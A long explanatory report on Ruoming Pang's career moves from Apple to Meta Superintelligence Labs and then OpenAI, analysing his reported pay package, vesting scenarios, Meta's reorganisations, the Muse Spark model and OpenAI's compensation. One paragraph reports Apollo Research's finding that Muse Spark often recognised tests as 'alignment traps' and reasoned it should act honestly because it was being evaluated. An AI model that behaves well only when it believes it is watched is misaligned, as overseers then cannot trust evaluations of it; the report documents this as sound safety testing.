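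But no report describes anyone at Apple making that argument, and Apple had sufficient reason to choose Google without it. Its 2025 server model trailed the older GPT-4o, even though Pang's team had nearly all its senior people when it built the model. If Pang had stayed, he would have needed to close that gap within months, on a budget that KrASIA describes as conservative compared with OpenAI's. His departure may have made the choice quicker or easier, but Apple would probably have chosen Google anyway.

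## The pay package of more than $200 million

On 7 July 2025 Gurman reported in Bloomberg that Meta had offered Pang "tens of millions of dollars per year". On 9 July he and a colleague, Riley Griffin, reported a package of more than $200 million over several years. Their sources declined to be named because Meta had not announced the terms, according to The Japan Times, which carried the report.

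The two figures are compatible, since $200 million comes to $50 million a year over four years, or about $33 million a year over six. A month later, Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) still gave only the yearly figure.

According to Ticong's *Zuckerberg Spends Big* (2025), Meta, Apple and Pang all declined to comment on the second report. The $200 million figure therefore comes only from unnamed people who spoke to one news organisation, though other outlets have since repeated it.

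Some of those outlets also changed what the figure meant. KrASIA mistakenly called it annual pay, which would make the package worth $800 million over four years. TweakTown's *Meta paid an insane $200 million signing bonus* treated it as a payment for joining, although the article lists a salary and shares among its parts. If it had been a signing bonus, Pang would have received the whole sum at the start and had little financial reason to stay.

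Bloomberg wrote that the package far exceeded the pay of Apple's leaders other than Tim Cook, but 9to5Mac took this to mean that it exceeded Cook's as well. Cook made $74.6 million in 2024, including $58.1 million in shares, according to Entrepreneur. Pang's total package was larger than Cook's pay for that year, but at $50 million a year he would have earned about a third less than Cook.

He would still have earned far more than other engineers at Meta. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) reports that software engineers there had base salaries of up to $480,000, which shares and bonuses could double or triple. Pang's $50 million is about 35 times even the tripled amount. Meta was cutting most employees' yearly share awards by about 10% in 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited by HR Brew (2025).

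### The parts and the conditions

Pay packages for MSL recruits generally consist of a base salary, a signing bonus and Meta shares, which are the largest part, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by 9to5Mac. The salary and bonus are often significant cash payments, and the bonus may be higher for someone who gives up a large stake in a startup. That did not apply to Pang, who was leaving Apple, though he may have had unvested Apple shares that he wanted Meta to replace.

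No report says how Meta divided Pang's $200 million among the three parts. heise online's *Apple AI expert poached* infers from the large proportion of shares that Meta had to put up relatively little cash. Cash was probably a small proportion of the package, but even 5% would be $10 million.

Much of the money depended on performance targets and "years of loyalty", according to TipRanks' summary of the Bloomberg report. Recruits might not receive all of it if they left early or if Meta's shares did badly. Outlets differ on what the targets were. MacRumors' *Meta Offered Apple AI Executive Over $200 Million to Leave* mentions "performance milestones", Ticong mentions company performance, and AppleInsider gives the example of Meta's share price growing by a set percentage in a year. The difference would matter to an engineer like Pang, who could do a lot to get a training system ready on time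 but had very little influence over the share price.

Accounts of the timing conflict more seriously. AppleInsider reports that the shares vest over more than the usual four years, and *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, an article from the summer of 2025, reports that they may. But Lutz writes that share grants in Meta's top offers often vest immediately. Fortune used generative AI for the first draft of Lutz's article, which cites no source for the claim, and immediate vesting is hard to reconcile with money that recruits unlock over years. However, *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* also reports that the readily available part of some Meta offers was very large. Some recruits probably got a lot of money early, and Pang may have been one of them.

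### What seven months could have paid

Pang's contract is not public, so any estimate of what he received has to start from assumptions. Suppose that Meta promised him a $10 million signing bonus and $190 million in shares over four years, and leave out his salary, taxes and any change in the share price. If the shares vest every three months, there are 16 equal instalments:

$190 million ÷ 16 = $11.875 million

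Seven months include two full quarters, so two of the 16 instalments vest, worth $23.75 million. With the $10 million bonus, he receives $33.75 million, about 17% of the $200 million headline value. He forfeits the other 14 instalments, worth $166.25 million, when he resigns.

With a one-year vesting cliff, Pang would have only the $10 million bonus after seven months. A repayment clause could require him to return that too. If the amount he owed fell by a twelfth for each month worked, he would keep about $5.8 million and return about $4.2 million.

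If half of the shares instead depend on a milestone not met by February, only $95 million would vest on the ordinary schedule, and two instalments would be worth $11.9 million instead of $23.75 million. A longer schedule would reduce the amount less. If all the shares vested over five years in 20 instalments of $9.5 million, two would be worth $19 million.

### Meta's usual vesting rules

Meta said in its annual report for 2024 that its restricted stock generally vests over four years of service. Ordinary employees' yearly awards vest every three months, according to HR Brew. A financial planner's guide for Meta staff, *Important Meta Benefit Plan Features and Dates*, gives the dates as the 15th of February, May, August and November.

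Meta had to publish the terms of another large package from the same period because the recruit was a top executive. In January 2026 it appointed Dina Powell McCormick, a former Goldman Sachs partner and White House official, as president and vice chairman. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists a $1 million salary, a $2 million signing bonus, a target annual bonus of twice her salary, and $60 million in restricted stock. The stock vests quarterly over four years, as long as she still works for Meta on each vesting date. The filing doesn't mention a one-year cliff or a repayment clause, though a short public summary could omit such details.

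Her dates fit the example. She started on 12 January, and her first shares were due to vest on 15 May, so she skipped the February date and waited about four months. On the same pattern, a recruit who started in early or mid-July would skip August and receive shares on 15 November and 15 February. Pang would have received both instalments only if he still worked at Meta on 15 February. The Information reported his move ten days later, and his exact last day is not public. If he left before 15 February, he would have received one instalment, worth $11.9 million. If his shares had started vesting in August, he could have received three, worth $35.6 million.

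Meta also agreed to pay Powell McCormick cash for part of an earlier share award if, within two years, it dismissed her without cause or she resigned for "good reason". Recruits with bargaining power can ask for this protection, but it probably would not have helped Pang, since it does not normally cover someone who leaves for a competitor.

### The share price

These estimates also depend on Meta's share price, because a company normally converts an award into a fixed number of shares at the start. Meta's market value was just over $1.8 trillion around the end of June 2025, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta’s Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is ‘Being Dishonest’*. Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2025) lists about 2.51 billion shares outstanding on 25 July. Dividing the market value by the number of shares gives a price of roughly $717 per share.

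Meta reported that 15.8 million employee shares vested in the first quarter of 2026 and were worth $10.1 billion when they vested, or about $640 each. This is the best guide to the share price in February, and it should be close to the mid-month price because the regular vesting date that quarter is 15 February.

The share price had therefore fallen by about 11% during Pang's time at Meta. At $717, a $190 million award is about 265,000 shares. At $640, those shares are worth about $170 million, and two instalments are worth $21.2 million instead of $23.75 million. The next table combines this fall with the other terms and, for simplicity, values both instalments at the February price, although the first would have vested in November.

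| Assumed terms, after seven months | At $717 a share | At $640 a share |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly vesting, bonus kept | $33.75 million | $31.2 million |
| Quarterly vesting, bonus repaid | $23.75 million | $21.2 million |
| Half the shares tied to a missed milestone, bonus kept | $21.9 million | $20.6 million |
| Half the shares tied to a missed milestone, bonus repaid | $11.9 million | $10.6 million |
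| One-year cliff, bonus kept | $10 million | $10 million |
| One-year cliff, bonus repaid | Nothing | Nothing |

The rows with quarterly vesting are more likely than those with a cliff, given Meta's normal practice. There is no comparable evidence about repayment or milestones. Whatever the terms, Pang would have given up most of the package by leaving, unless OpenAI agreed to replace some of it.

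An 11% fall in Meta's share price takes only 11% off the value of shares that vest with time alone, but it can make an award tied to the share price worthless. If Meta had promised Pang extra shares on condition that its share price rose by a set percentage in his first year, as in AppleInsider's example, he was on track to receive none of them at the time he left.

Meta used an extreme form of this condition a month later, in March 2026, when it gave several senior executives options to buy its shares at fixed prices. These prices ranged from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12, according to Chen and Yu in *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance*. Each option pays nothing unless the market price rises above its fixed price, and the options expire if the market price does not rise far enough within five years. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, also received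 79,324 restricted shares. If the market price reached $3,727.12, his options and shares would be worth $921 million.

The Standard's *Meta boosts top executives pay with stock options* reported that Meta closed at $592.92 on 24 March. At that price, Bosworth's restricted shares were worth about $47 million and his options would have paid nothing, though a headline could accurately put his award at up to $921 million. Nobody has reported that Pang had options like these, but his $200 million could also include money that depended on targets Meta might never reach.

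### Other offers in the summer of 2025

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) attributes the $300 million figure for Meta's largest offers to Wired, a technology magazine. Some offers were worth more than $100 million in the first year alone.

The clearest reported case is Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington. He had started Molmo, a chatbot that works with images and text, at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. The New York Times reported that Meta agreed to pay him $250 million over four years, with potentially up to $100 million of it in the first year, according to Axios. He had reportedly turned down an offer of about half the total before Zuckerberg met him in person.

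| Package | Total | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest offers reported by Wired | Up to $300 million | Four years | $75 million |
| Matt Deitke | $250 million | Four years | $62.5 million |
| Ruoming Pang | More than $200 million | Several years | $50 million, if four years |
| Dina Powell McCormick | About $74 million | Four years | $18.5 million |

Only Powell McCormick's terms are public. Her total adds four years of salary and target bonuses to her signing bonus and shares, and it too depends on the share price. The Decoder put Pang "somewhere in the middle" of Meta's reported offers. Meta reportedly offered Andrew Tulloch, co-founder of the startup Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, though Meta disputed this.

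Experience does not explain these differences, since Deitke was at the start of his career and his reported package was larger than Pang's. Recruits also had different alternatives, and someone willing to refuse a first offer could get a much higher one.

The example for Pang could also be too low if his pay was weighted towards the first year, as Deitke's could be. Split evenly over four years, Deitke's $250 million would come to $62.5 million a year, but he could receive up to $100 million, or 40%, in the first. If Meta had paid Pang 40% of his $200 million in his first year, in four equal instalments, he would have received $40 million from two of them. A recruit who expects to stay only briefly would want this arrangement, but a company worried about early departures would want to pay more in later years.

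### What Meta disputed

Sam Altman started the argument over these figures in mid-June 2025, when he said on his brother Jack's podcast that "a lot of people on our team" had been offered $100 million signing bonuses and even more than that in yearly pay.

Bosworth responded to Altman at a staff meeting on 26 June, in remarks that leaked to The Verge. He called Altman "dishonest" for suggesting that Meta made such offers to everyone it approached. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes more of the exchange, in which Bosworth also called the claim "just a lie" but added that Meta was filling "a small number of leadership roles" and that "those people do command a premium". He said the $100 million was "all these different things", not a signing bonus.

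Bosworth disputed how many people received such offers and what form the money took, but he accepted that some very large offers existed. The Decoder's *Meta CTO confirms massive offers for top AI executives* (2025) could therefore treat his denial as a confirmation.

*Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay* explains that reports used the same $100 million figure for quite different kinds of payment. Altman described it as cash for joining. According to Wired, Bosworth told staff that Meta had offered some recruits $100 million as total compensation. Wired also reported, without giving a source, that $100 million was the first year's pay in some larger deals. A recruit would receive the $100 million almost immediately in Altman's version, but might have to stay for years to collect it all in Bosworth's. In Wired's version, the recruit would receive more after the first year.

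Several reports claimed that Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, had been given $100 million to sign. Beyer, too, denied the claim, calling it "fake news", according to Axios. He knew his own terms, so his denial is good evidence against the claim, though it does not reveal what Meta paid him.

Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, went further than Bosworth. He said that reports of packages worth up to $300 million were false and that Meta's pay had been "misrepresented all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*, which also reports that none of the ten people Meta had hired from OpenAI was offered $300 million. Stone called the reports about Tulloch's offer "inaccurate and ridiculous", but he did not give the correct figures, and Meta declined to discuss what it paid its AI recruits. He may have meant that the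 totals were wrong, or that reporters were counting money that recruits would receive only if several conditions were met.

OpenAI and Meta both had reasons to distort their accounts of the pay offers. Altman wanted his staff to see the people who left as mercenaries, a word he used in a message to OpenAI researchers. High figures supported that argument, although the remaining staff could also see from them what they might earn elsewhere. Meta had thousands of engineers on ordinary pay and more recruits to negotiate with, so it had good reason to make its largest offers sound rare.

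Bosworth spoke nearly two weeks before Bloomberg reported Pang's package, and Stone's reported denials concerned the $300 million figure and Tulloch. Neither man is on record disputing the $200 million. Pang's package fits what Bosworth conceded, since Pang had led a large team and was joining to run Meta's AI infrastructure. Deitke's package is harder to reconcile with that concession, because Meta hired him as a researcher.

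## Seven months at Meta Superintelligence Labs

Meta never published a job description for Pang, and some coverage got his role wrong. Wang has led the superintelligence unit from the start, as his company profile, Meta's *Alexandr Wang*, confirms, but Digibangla Tech's *Pang Departs Apple for Meta AI Unit* (2025) reported that Pang would lead it. Meta put Pang to work on infrastructure for its largest models, although Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* reported that Meta recruited him for his expertise in small models that run on a device. The Org lists his title as AI Research Scientist, which is too general to show what he did.

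### The August 2025 reorganisation

Pang had been at Meta for just over a month when Wang reorganised MSL. Wang told staff in an internal email that "superintelligence is coming" and split the division into four groups, according to The American Bazaar's summary of a Business Insider report.

Wang led TBD Lab, short for "to be determined", which took charge of Meta's large language models. FAIR remained the general research group. Friedman ran products and applied research with Daniel Gross, the former head of Safe Superintelligence. Aparna Ramani, a vice president who already ran Meta's infrastructure for AI, data and software developers, led the fourth group, MSL Infra, according to Capital Brief's *Meta splits AI division into four new groups in latest restructuring*.

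Wang also dissolved the team that had worked on Meta's generative AI before MSL existed, and moved its two leaders to other projects under him. The New York Times reported that Meta would abandon Behemoth after disappointing tests. TBD Lab would therefore build a new model instead of fixing Behemoth.

The Information counted this as Meta's fourth AI reorganisation in six months, while ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* counted three in three months. The same week, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had paused hiring across the AI division, which a company spokesman described as basic organisational planning. Investors were also watching the cost. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) said investors cared about superintelligence mainly as a way to improve Meta's products and sell more advertising.

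TBD Lab stayed small. Susan Li, Meta's finance chief, told investors in September that it had "a few dozen" researchers and engineers, according to Reuters' *Meta's TBD Lab research unit has 'a few dozen' researchers and engineers* (2025). By the following June it had about 100, who worked in a part of Meta's headquarters that required a special badge.

### Where Pang worked and who else ran infrastructure

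Pang probably worked in TBD Lab, not in Ramani's group. The Information expected Pang and four other recent recruits, Jack Rae, Jiahui Yu, Hongyu Ren and Pei Sun, to be among the lab's leads. An unofficial, undated *Meta AI Organization Chart* lists the same five people. It assigns the main stage of training to Rae, the later stages to Ren and Sun, models that handle images as well as text to Yu, and "TBD Infrastructure" to Pang. Ramani's MSL Infra is on a separate branch. The chart may be based on The Information's report, so the two sources may not be independent.

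Reuters later described Pang more broadly as overseeing AI infrastructure for MSL. The descriptions are compatible if he ran the systems for TBD Lab's models while Ramani's group served the whole division. The work of at least two other executives could also be described as "infrastructure".

| Executive | Responsibility | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang | AI infrastructure at MSL, probably for TBD Lab's models | July 2025 to February 2026 |
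| Aparna Ramani | MSL Infra, the division's infrastructure group | From August 2025; announced her departure in April 2026 |
| Santosh Janardhan | Meta's global infrastructure, and co-head of Meta Compute | Co-head from January 2026 |
| Daniel Gross | Co-head of Meta Compute | From January 2026 |

No public report names Pang's manager. It was most likely Wang, who ran TBD Lab himself. *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, an organisation chart by Mann and Huang last updated on 23 January 2026, shows more than 60 leaders and researchers in the division, nearly 30 of them reporting directly to Wang.

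No one has published an account of Pang's daily work. It probably resembled the training infrastructure work he had directed at Apple with AXLearn.

### Job cuts and a larger computing plan

On 22 October 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta was cutting about 600 jobs at MSL, a division of roughly 3,000 people. Axios reported that the cuts affected FAIR, product teams and infrastructure staff but not TBD Lab. Wang argued in a memo that a smaller team would need fewer conversations to reach a decision. If Pang was in TBD Lab, the cuts spared his own engineers.

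Meanwhile, Meta was planning to spend far more on computing. Zuckerberg later said on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, that at the end of 2025 Meta was preparing to commit something like $100 billion or $200 billion before anyone had seen the new models. He recalled asking Wang whether he was sure it would work.

In mid-January 2026 Zuckerberg announced Meta Compute, a "top-level initiative" to manage the company's AI computing capacity and eventually build hundreds of gigawatts of it. Prometheus, by comparison, was designed for about one gigawatt. Mann's *How Meta Is Reshaping Its Organization for an AI Computing Blitz* reports that Janardhan and Gross co-led the initiative and reported directly to Zuckerberg. Janardhan kept responsibility for building and running the data centres, and Gross took on long-term capacity planning and deals with suppliers.

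Meta Compute's job was different from Pang's. It had to work out how much capacity Meta would need and how to get it, not how to train models on it. But the announcement put the largest infrastructure decisions under two people outside Pang's lab about five weeks before he left. No report suggests that it changed his duties or influenced his decision to leave.

The expansion also made the engineering harder. Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues (2026), in *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*, call Meta's build-up "the most aggressive compute ramp we've ever seen". They also describe "scale-across", or linking separate data centres to work together, over distances of more than 2,000 kilometres. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel that far through optical fibre, a very long wait during training. Apple had faced a milder version of this problem with the slow links between its groups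 of TPUs. Pang's experience was relevant, though it isn't known whether he worked on Meta's long-distance links.

### The training systems behind Muse Spark

Pang left Meta in the week before 25 February, according to Reuters. On 8 April 2026, Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from MSL. "Nine months ago we rebuilt our AI stack from scratch," Wang wrote that day in a post quoted by The Next Web (2026), and his list of what was new began with infrastructure. Pang joined around the start of those nine months, in early July 2025, and stayed for about seven of them. The main stage of training comes well before a release, so much of the work on Muse Spark's training systems must have happened while he was there.

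*Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that Meta's engineers trained a series of small models with the new methods and fitted a curve to the results to estimate how much computation a given level of performance would require. They found they could match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computation. Meta credits this to changes in the model's design, the optimisation method and the choice of training data.

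That figure can't be used to judge Pang's work, because it measures arithmetic operations, not chip time. Suppose Maverick needed 1,000 units of arithmetic to reach some level and the new method needs 100. The saving is tenfold whether the chips run at 20% or 40% of their peak speed. An infrastructure team that raised the speed from 20% to 40% would halve the time and cost of training without changing Meta's figure. Good infrastructure could have helped indirectly, by letting researchers test more ideas before they settled on a method.

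Meta's results for reinforcement learning are closer to Pang's field. The company describes reinforcement learning at large scale as "notoriously prone to instability" and reports that its new systems produced smooth gains. With more training, the model's rate of solving a problem on one attempt rose steadily, as did its rate of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If only the first rate had risen, the model might have been settling on one approach and losing the variety that helps with harder problems. Accuracy also rose on tasks that were not in the training data.

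Reinforcement learning is partly a systems problem, because training can go wrong if the machines that generate answers fall out of sync with those that update the model. Meta did not say which changes made its training stable, or who made them.

The Financial Times' *Inside Alexandr Wang's bid to revive Meta's AI edge* gave a less flattering account in June 2026. Several people told the newspaper that an effort to write an entirely new codebase for training models had faced challenges. Muse Spark used some of Meta's older infrastructure, including code and datasets associated with Llama 4, so Wang's phrase "from scratch" annoyed some employees, who felt that he was ignoring the Llama team's contribution. Meta also used other developers' open models in the training, including Chinese ones.

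The codebase matters in judging Pang because he had overseen the creation of the same kind of system at Apple. He was probably involved in Meta's, but the Financial Times does not say so, and its sources are anonymous. He reportedly told colleagues before leaving that MSL's infrastructure was in good shape. Both accounts could be true, because a training system can work well and still contain a lot of old code. Apple had been developing AXLearn for years by the time it described the system in 2025, so an unfinished replacement at Meta after seven months would not be surprising.

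It is also unclear which computers trained Muse Spark, the first of the Muse models. In *Inside Prometheus*, Kevin Lee (not Pang's former colleague Mark Lee), Bayani and colleagues (2026) say that Meta's infrastructure, including the first phase of the Prometheus cluster, made the Muse models possible. But they were writing in October, after Meta had released several more Muse models, and Prometheus may have trained only the later ones.

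No public source shows how much Pang contributed to Muse Spark. The timing and his job make it likely that he contributed to the systems that trained it, but they don't show how much he improved those systems or whether another experienced engineer would have done as well.

### How Muse Spark compared with its rivals

Muse Spark brought Meta back into competition with the leading developers. Fortune (2026) described the model as competitive with those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on many tests, though it did not lead on all of them. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests of AI models, ranked it among the top five.

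Muse Spark's best results were in health and web research. On HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical questions from OpenAI, it scored 42.8%, and OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 came second with 40.1%, according to *Life After Llama*. On DeepSearchQA, a test of finding answers by browsing the web, Muse Spark scored 74.8%, against 73.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. These are narrow leads, and Meta ran the tests itself. In a slower mode that runs several copies of the model on a problem in parallel, Muse Spark scored 58% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test covering many academic subjects.

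Meta admitted in its announcement that the model was weaker at coding and at long tasks it had to carry out on its own. Several employees who tried it for software development told the Financial Times that they still preferred Anthropic's Claude. One former employee said that Wang and Zuckerberg had "set a pretty low bar". But Russ Salakhutdinov, a former vice president of AI research at Meta, called the amount TBD Lab had done in a short time "very impressive".

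Outside researchers could not easily settle the matter because they could not download Muse Spark. Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026) reported that the model, unlike Llama, was closed. Meta used it mainly in its own products and gave only a few other companies direct access.

Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception and other dangerous behaviour in AI models, tested Muse Spark before its release. It found that Muse Spark recognised when it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had observed. The model frequently identified a scenario as an "alignment trap" and reasoned that it should behave honestly because it was being evaluated. Such a model might behave worse when it believes no one is checking. Meta's follow-up found early signs that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in a small number of tests,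 none of them about hazardous abilities, and the company decided that this was no reason to delay the release.

Meta's shares rose 6.5% that day, according to The Information's *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market*. Expectations had been low because The New York Times had reported a month earlier that the model was delayed. In July, Meta released an update, Muse Spark 1.1, which it claimed surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The update was still behind their best models on one coding measure, according to Weiss (2026) in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark*.

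### Who took over Pang's duties

No report identifies Pang's successor. Meta made several related appointments in the weeks after he left, but none clearly filled his position. In March it created an applied AI engineering organisation under Maher Saba, a vice president who had worked on virtual and augmented reality.

In April, three leaders of Stargate, OpenAI's huge data centre programme, agreed to join Meta, according to people cited in Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Stargate Leaders Plan to Join Meta Platforms* (2026). Peter Hoeschele had played a critical role in the programme, Shamez Hemani had worked on computing strategy and business development, and Anuj Saharan had helped lead the computing organisation. Their experience was mainly in obtaining computing capacity, so they were better suited to Meta Compute than to Pang's old job.

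Ramani, the other executive who had run MSL's infrastructure, might have been able to absorb some of Pang's responsibilities. But on 14 April, within two months of his exit, she announced that she was leaving Meta after nearly a decade, according to TinyFish.

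## The move from Meta to OpenAI in February 2026

OpenAI recruited Pang aggressively for several months before he left Meta, according to Reuters' summary of a report by The Information. Since he spent only about seven months at Meta, the recruiting probably began in 2025, while MSL was still working on its first model.

Reuters wrote on Wednesday 25 February that Pang had left Meta "last week", which suggests the week of 16 February. Business Today (2026) reported that he joined OpenAI that same week, so he had at most a few days between the two jobs. Meta's regular vesting date was Sunday 15 February, so if his shares followed the usual schedule, he left just after an instalment vested. Employees who plan to resign have good reason to wait for a vesting date, though no outlet has reported that Pang did.

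An OpenAI spokesperson had confirmed the hire to The Information, but Business Today noted on 26 February that the company had not formally announced it.

### The proposed reasons

Pang is not known to have given a public reason for leaving. Outlook Business, which also relied on The Information, reported that he had told colleagues he was happy at Meta and had spoken well of its infrastructure. These remarks are second-hand, and an employee talking to a competitor has a motive to sound content. Pang also oversaw the systems he was praising. But if he was sincere, OpenAI's offer probably mattered more than any dissatisfaction with Meta.

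Journalists have suggested several explanations for the move. Observer inferred from the months OpenAI spent recruiting Pang that its pay package was "likely substantial". It also wrote that companies across the industry use such packages to persuade researchers that their own vision of superintelligence will win. Business Today described the move as part of a wider concentration of talent in organisations that can build and run frontier models at scale. This is consistent with the two companies' records in February, when OpenAI had released several generations of leading models and MSL had released none. But Google and Anthropic fit the description equally well, so it doesn't explain why he chose OpenAI.

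Observer also placed Pang's exit among a series of departures from MSL and recalled LeCun's criticism that Wang lacked experience in AI research. It offered no evidence that Pang shared this opinion, and his reported comments to colleagues suggest that he was not unhappy with the leadership.

All of this is conjecture, since none of these journalists cites Pang or anyone close to him on his motives. Money is the easiest explanation to examine because much is known about how OpenAI pays its staff.

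### What OpenAI could offer

OpenAI's employees received an average of $1.5 million in stock in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fore (2026) in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*. Observer describes the same sum as salary and equity combined, but Fore counts only stock. His figure is consistent with Nusca (2025), *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, which reported that OpenAI expected to spend $6 billion on stock pay that year, or $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. The $6 billion amounted to about 46% of OpenAI's revenue. The closest precedent Fore gives is Google around the time it went public, when the average was about a sixth as high after adjusting for inflation.

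Pang's pay at OpenAI is probably far above this average. Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune that a research scientist at a well-funded startup can receive a stock grant of $2 million to $4 million. Pang's Meta package was much larger and would have averaged $50 million a year over four years. To match it, OpenAI would have had to pay him about 33 times its average stock award.

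OpenAI could have afforded to pay one person $50 million a year, which is less than 1% of the $6 billion it spent on stock for its entire staff. Paying a hundred people at that rate would cost $5 billion a year, nearly as much as that total. OpenAI therefore has good reason to keep an exceptional package secret, whatever the package's size.

OpenAI also made its shares easier to obtain while it was probably courting Pang. It cut its vesting cliff from the usual 12 months to six in April 2025, and told staff in December that it was dropping the cliff. Fidji Simo, who ran its applications business, said the company wanted to encourage new employees to take risks, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Nusca adds that OpenAI didn't want them to fear losing their jobs before they received any shares. Musk's xAI had made a similar change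 that summer.

Suppose an engineer receives $48 in shares that vest over four years at $1 a month. After five months, the engineer has $5 without a cliff and nothing with a cliff of six or twelve months. After eight months, the engineer has $8 with no cliff or a six-month one, but nothing with a twelve-month one. From one year onwards, the total is the same in all three cases. Dropping the cliff therefore doesn't raise the pay of someone who stays at least a year, but it makes moving less risky. Pang had just given up several years of unvested shares at Meta, and under the old rule he would have waited six months or a year for any new ones to vest.

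The shares might also rise in value. Investors reportedly valued OpenAI at $830 billion in February 2026, and Fore wrote that the company planned an initial public offering (IPO) later that year. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June, when its valuation was $852 billion, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September it sought new investment at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investors showed less interest than it expected, and by December it had lowered the target to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

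The last column of this table shows what $100 of shares granted at the February valuation would be worth at each later one.

| Month in 2026 | Valuation of OpenAI | Status | $100 of shares from February |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $830 billion | Reported for its latest funding round | $100 |
| June | $852 billion | At the time of the IPO filing | $103 |
| September | At least $1.4 trillion | Sought from investors | At least $169 |
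| December | $1.25 trillion | Sought from investors | $151 |

These gains are too high if OpenAI issued more shares in the meantime, because each existing share would then represent a smaller part of the company. Without that dilution, a grant of about $110 million in February would be worth $166 million at the December target, roughly what Pang would have forfeited at Meta under the simplest assumptions about his contract. OpenAI might therefore have been able to replace his lost pay with a smaller grant, if he expected a rise of this size and was willing to wait for it.

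The wait for OpenAI to go public has grown longer since Pang joined. In August, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). Dina also reported that Anthropic had overtaken OpenAI on revenue and that OpenAI's losses were widening. In November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (Kitson, 2026). By December, EconoTimes reported, OpenAI was aiming for the first half of 2027.

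Pang could sell Meta shares on the stock exchange once they vested. OpenAI's staff have to wait for the listing or for a sale to investors, which the company occasionally arranges. He moved from shares with a known price to shares with a less certain value but more room to rise.

### His job at OpenAI

OpenAI did not disclose Pang's title, duties or pay when it hired him, according to Observer. A few months later he still had no official title, according to CRN's *OpenAI 5 Huge Hires From Google, Meta, OpenClaw And ServiceNow In 2026* (2026). CRN, a trade publication for technology suppliers, lists his position as "AI Model Leader, Technical Staff" and says he will work on foundation models and superintelligence research.

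This is weak evidence of what he does. In February, Observer had used very similar words to report that people widely expected him to continue in the same two areas, so CRN may have been repeating a forecast. CRN also wrongly describes him as the former head of MSL. The word "leader" seems to be CRN's own, since it calls Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, "AI Agent Leader, Technical Staff" while noting that his LinkedIn profile lists him only as "Member of Technical Staff".

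Steinberger's case also shows that someone can have an important job at OpenAI without a grand title. Altman had announced that Steinberger would "drive the next generation of personal agents". OpenAI also publicly described Noam Shazeer's role when it hired him from Google in June 2026. Shazeer helped invent the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 reported in *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had announced that Shazeer would lead research on model architecture. No comparable announcement about Pang is known.

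OpenAI may have had nothing to announce if Pang joined an existing team. It may also have preferred not to publicize work on training systems, which companies rarely discuss and few customers would notice.

### Who runs OpenAI's computing

If Pang returned to infrastructure, several senior people at OpenAI were already in charge of it. Brockman had a central role in building the company's infrastructure, according to a profile in Fortune (2025). He reports to Altman and spends most of his time writing code, according to The Information. Its July 2026 chart of OpenAI's leaders puts the company's staff at roughly 4,500.

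Sachin Katti joined OpenAI in November 2025 to work on its computing infrastructure. He came from Intel, where he had been chief technology and AI officer, and had also been a Stanford professor with a background in networking.

Uday Ruddarraju's responsibilities are the closest to Pang's old job at Meta. He joined OpenAI in July 2025, the month Pang joined Meta, after leading infrastructure engineering for xAI and the social network X. Before that, he spent nearly six years at the trading company Robinhood. OpenAI made him head of compute and infrastructure and promoted him to chief technology officer for compute after a year, according to Morris's *OpenAI Promotes Compute Infrastructure Leader to CTO Role*. He oversees the company's plans for computing capacity and the infrastructure for developing and training its frontier models.

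Pang could therefore be working under Ruddarraju on the systems that keep large training runs going. Or he could be in the research organisation, building the software that researchers use to define and train models, as he did at Apple with AXLearn. CRN's description makes the second possibility slightly more likely, but it is too unreliable to establish which is correct.

In April, Bloomberg reported the move of three Stargate leaders to Meta. Their departure left gaps in OpenAI's computing organisation, but probably not ones for Pang to fill, since the three had worked mainly on obtaining computing capacity.

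### The engineering problems he could work on

OpenAI described one part of its training infrastructure in May 2026, in *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training*. A single training step can involve many millions of data transfers between chips, and one late transfer can delay the whole job. Before OpenAI redesigned its network, one broken connection would often crash the job.

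OpenAI's solution is a set of networking rules called Multipath Reliable Connection, or MRC. Each chip's network interface can carry 800 gigabits a second. An ordinary design uses that capacity for one link to one switch, a device that passes data between machines. OpenAI splits it into eight 100-gigabit links, each to a separate network.

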